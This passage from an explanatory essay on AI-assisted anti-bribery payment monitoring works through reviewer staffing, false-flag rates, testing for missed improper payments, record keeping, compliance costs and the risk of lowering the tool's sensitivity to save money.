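**Staffing.** If each flag takes half an hour to review, the month's flags take 122 hours, less than one full-time job. If reviewers must call the sales office and ask for supporting documents, each flag could easily take two hours. That brings the total to 488 hours, or a little over three people at 150 working hours a month. A company should time a few dozen real reviews before deciding how many people it needs.

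Risk assessment can reduce the number of false flags. Suppose past cases suggest that all 50 improper payments are among 1,000 payments to foreign sales agents. Screening only those 1,000 would produce 19 false flags, so about 70 percent of the flags would be right. But the company would miss any improper payments among the other 9,000, so it would need good evidence for narrowing the search.

**Human review.** Because 82 percent of the flags are false alarms, a reviewer who cleared every one without looking would be right that often and might seem efficient. Even conscientious reviewers get used to clearing flags. The tool alone catches 90 percent of the 50 improper payments, but if reviewers wrongly clear one in five of the real cases it flags, the whole process stops only 36, or 72 percent. This is the practical problem behind Weldon's complaint about the "human in the loop", and it means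 the company has to test the reviewer and the tool together.

The five misses are harder to find. Many companies would take a random sample of the payments the tool did not flag, but this would probably miss them, since a sample of 200 from 9,756 payments has roughly a one in ten chance of including any of the five. It would be better to feed the system test invoices modeled on past bribery schemes, with safeguards so that none are paid, and count how many get through both the tool and the reviewers. Hotline reports and ordinary audits are also important because they don't depend on the tool's criteria for flagging payments.

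For each flag, the company should keep a record of the reason the tool gave, the version and settings in use, the reviewer's name, the documents the reviewer looked at, and the decision with a sentence explaining it. It should also record who chose the settings. That adds up to almost 3,000 files a year, but without them the company could not show that anybody thought about the 199 payments it released each month, or about any real case it released by mistake.

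### Cheaper compliance and the no-leniency warning

The argument that AI makes compliance much cheaper is right about the cost of reviewing payments. Reading all 10,000 payments at half an hour each would take 5,000 hours a month, or about 33 people, and the tool reduces that to one person. ACC Docket similarly says that AI lets compliance staff do more testing than they could by hand and frees them for other work.

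But few companies read every payment. If the manufacturer used to sample 100 a month, the tool more than doubles the number its staff must review. They also find 45 real cases a month, where previously they might have found one every other month. Each may require interviews, discipline, and a decision on whether to tell the government. The company is far better off knowing, but its compliance budget will probably rise, at least until the misconduct declines.

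Tsao and colleagues make the main argument on the other side, warning that a company should expect no leniency when its tool fails. They also predict that DOJ and regulators will increasingly expect compliance programs to use AI, so a company can't avoid the problem by not using it. Their warning is a prediction by defense lawyers and doesn't mean that any miss is fatal. The ECCP acknowledges that no program prevents every violation. A company that could show how it tested the tool, why it chose the settings and what it did after a miss would have a respectable answer about those five payments.

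The company would be in a much worse position if the tool had flagged an improper payment and a reviewer had cleared it in ten seconds or left it in a backlog for six months, because the software would have created a dated record of the warning the company ignored.

The Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) recently found that Bank of America had reported more than $5 billion in suspicious activity late or not at all. According to Compliance Podcast Network's *BOA Part 2*, FinCEN blamed deficiencies in internal controls and other parts of the bank's anti-money-laundering program, and its findings covered the bank's own transaction monitoring system. *BOA Part 2* cautions that the $5 billion figure does not mean all the money was criminal. It also points out that an automated system can run exactly as configured and still not do what the organization needs. Most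 companies do not have a bank's reporting duties, but any company that buys a monitoring tool has to choose its settings and can choose them badly.

Pressure to cut costs is most likely to do harm through those settings. Suppose the manufacturer makes the tool less sensitive because its only reviewer cannot keep up. False flags fall from 199 to about 100 a month, and the tool catches 80 percent of improper payments instead of 90. The reviewer's workload drops by more than 40 percent, but the tool misses ten improper payments a month instead of five. There may be good reasons to accept that, but the company is deciding how much bribery to let through, so a senior person outside the department that saves the money should make the decision.
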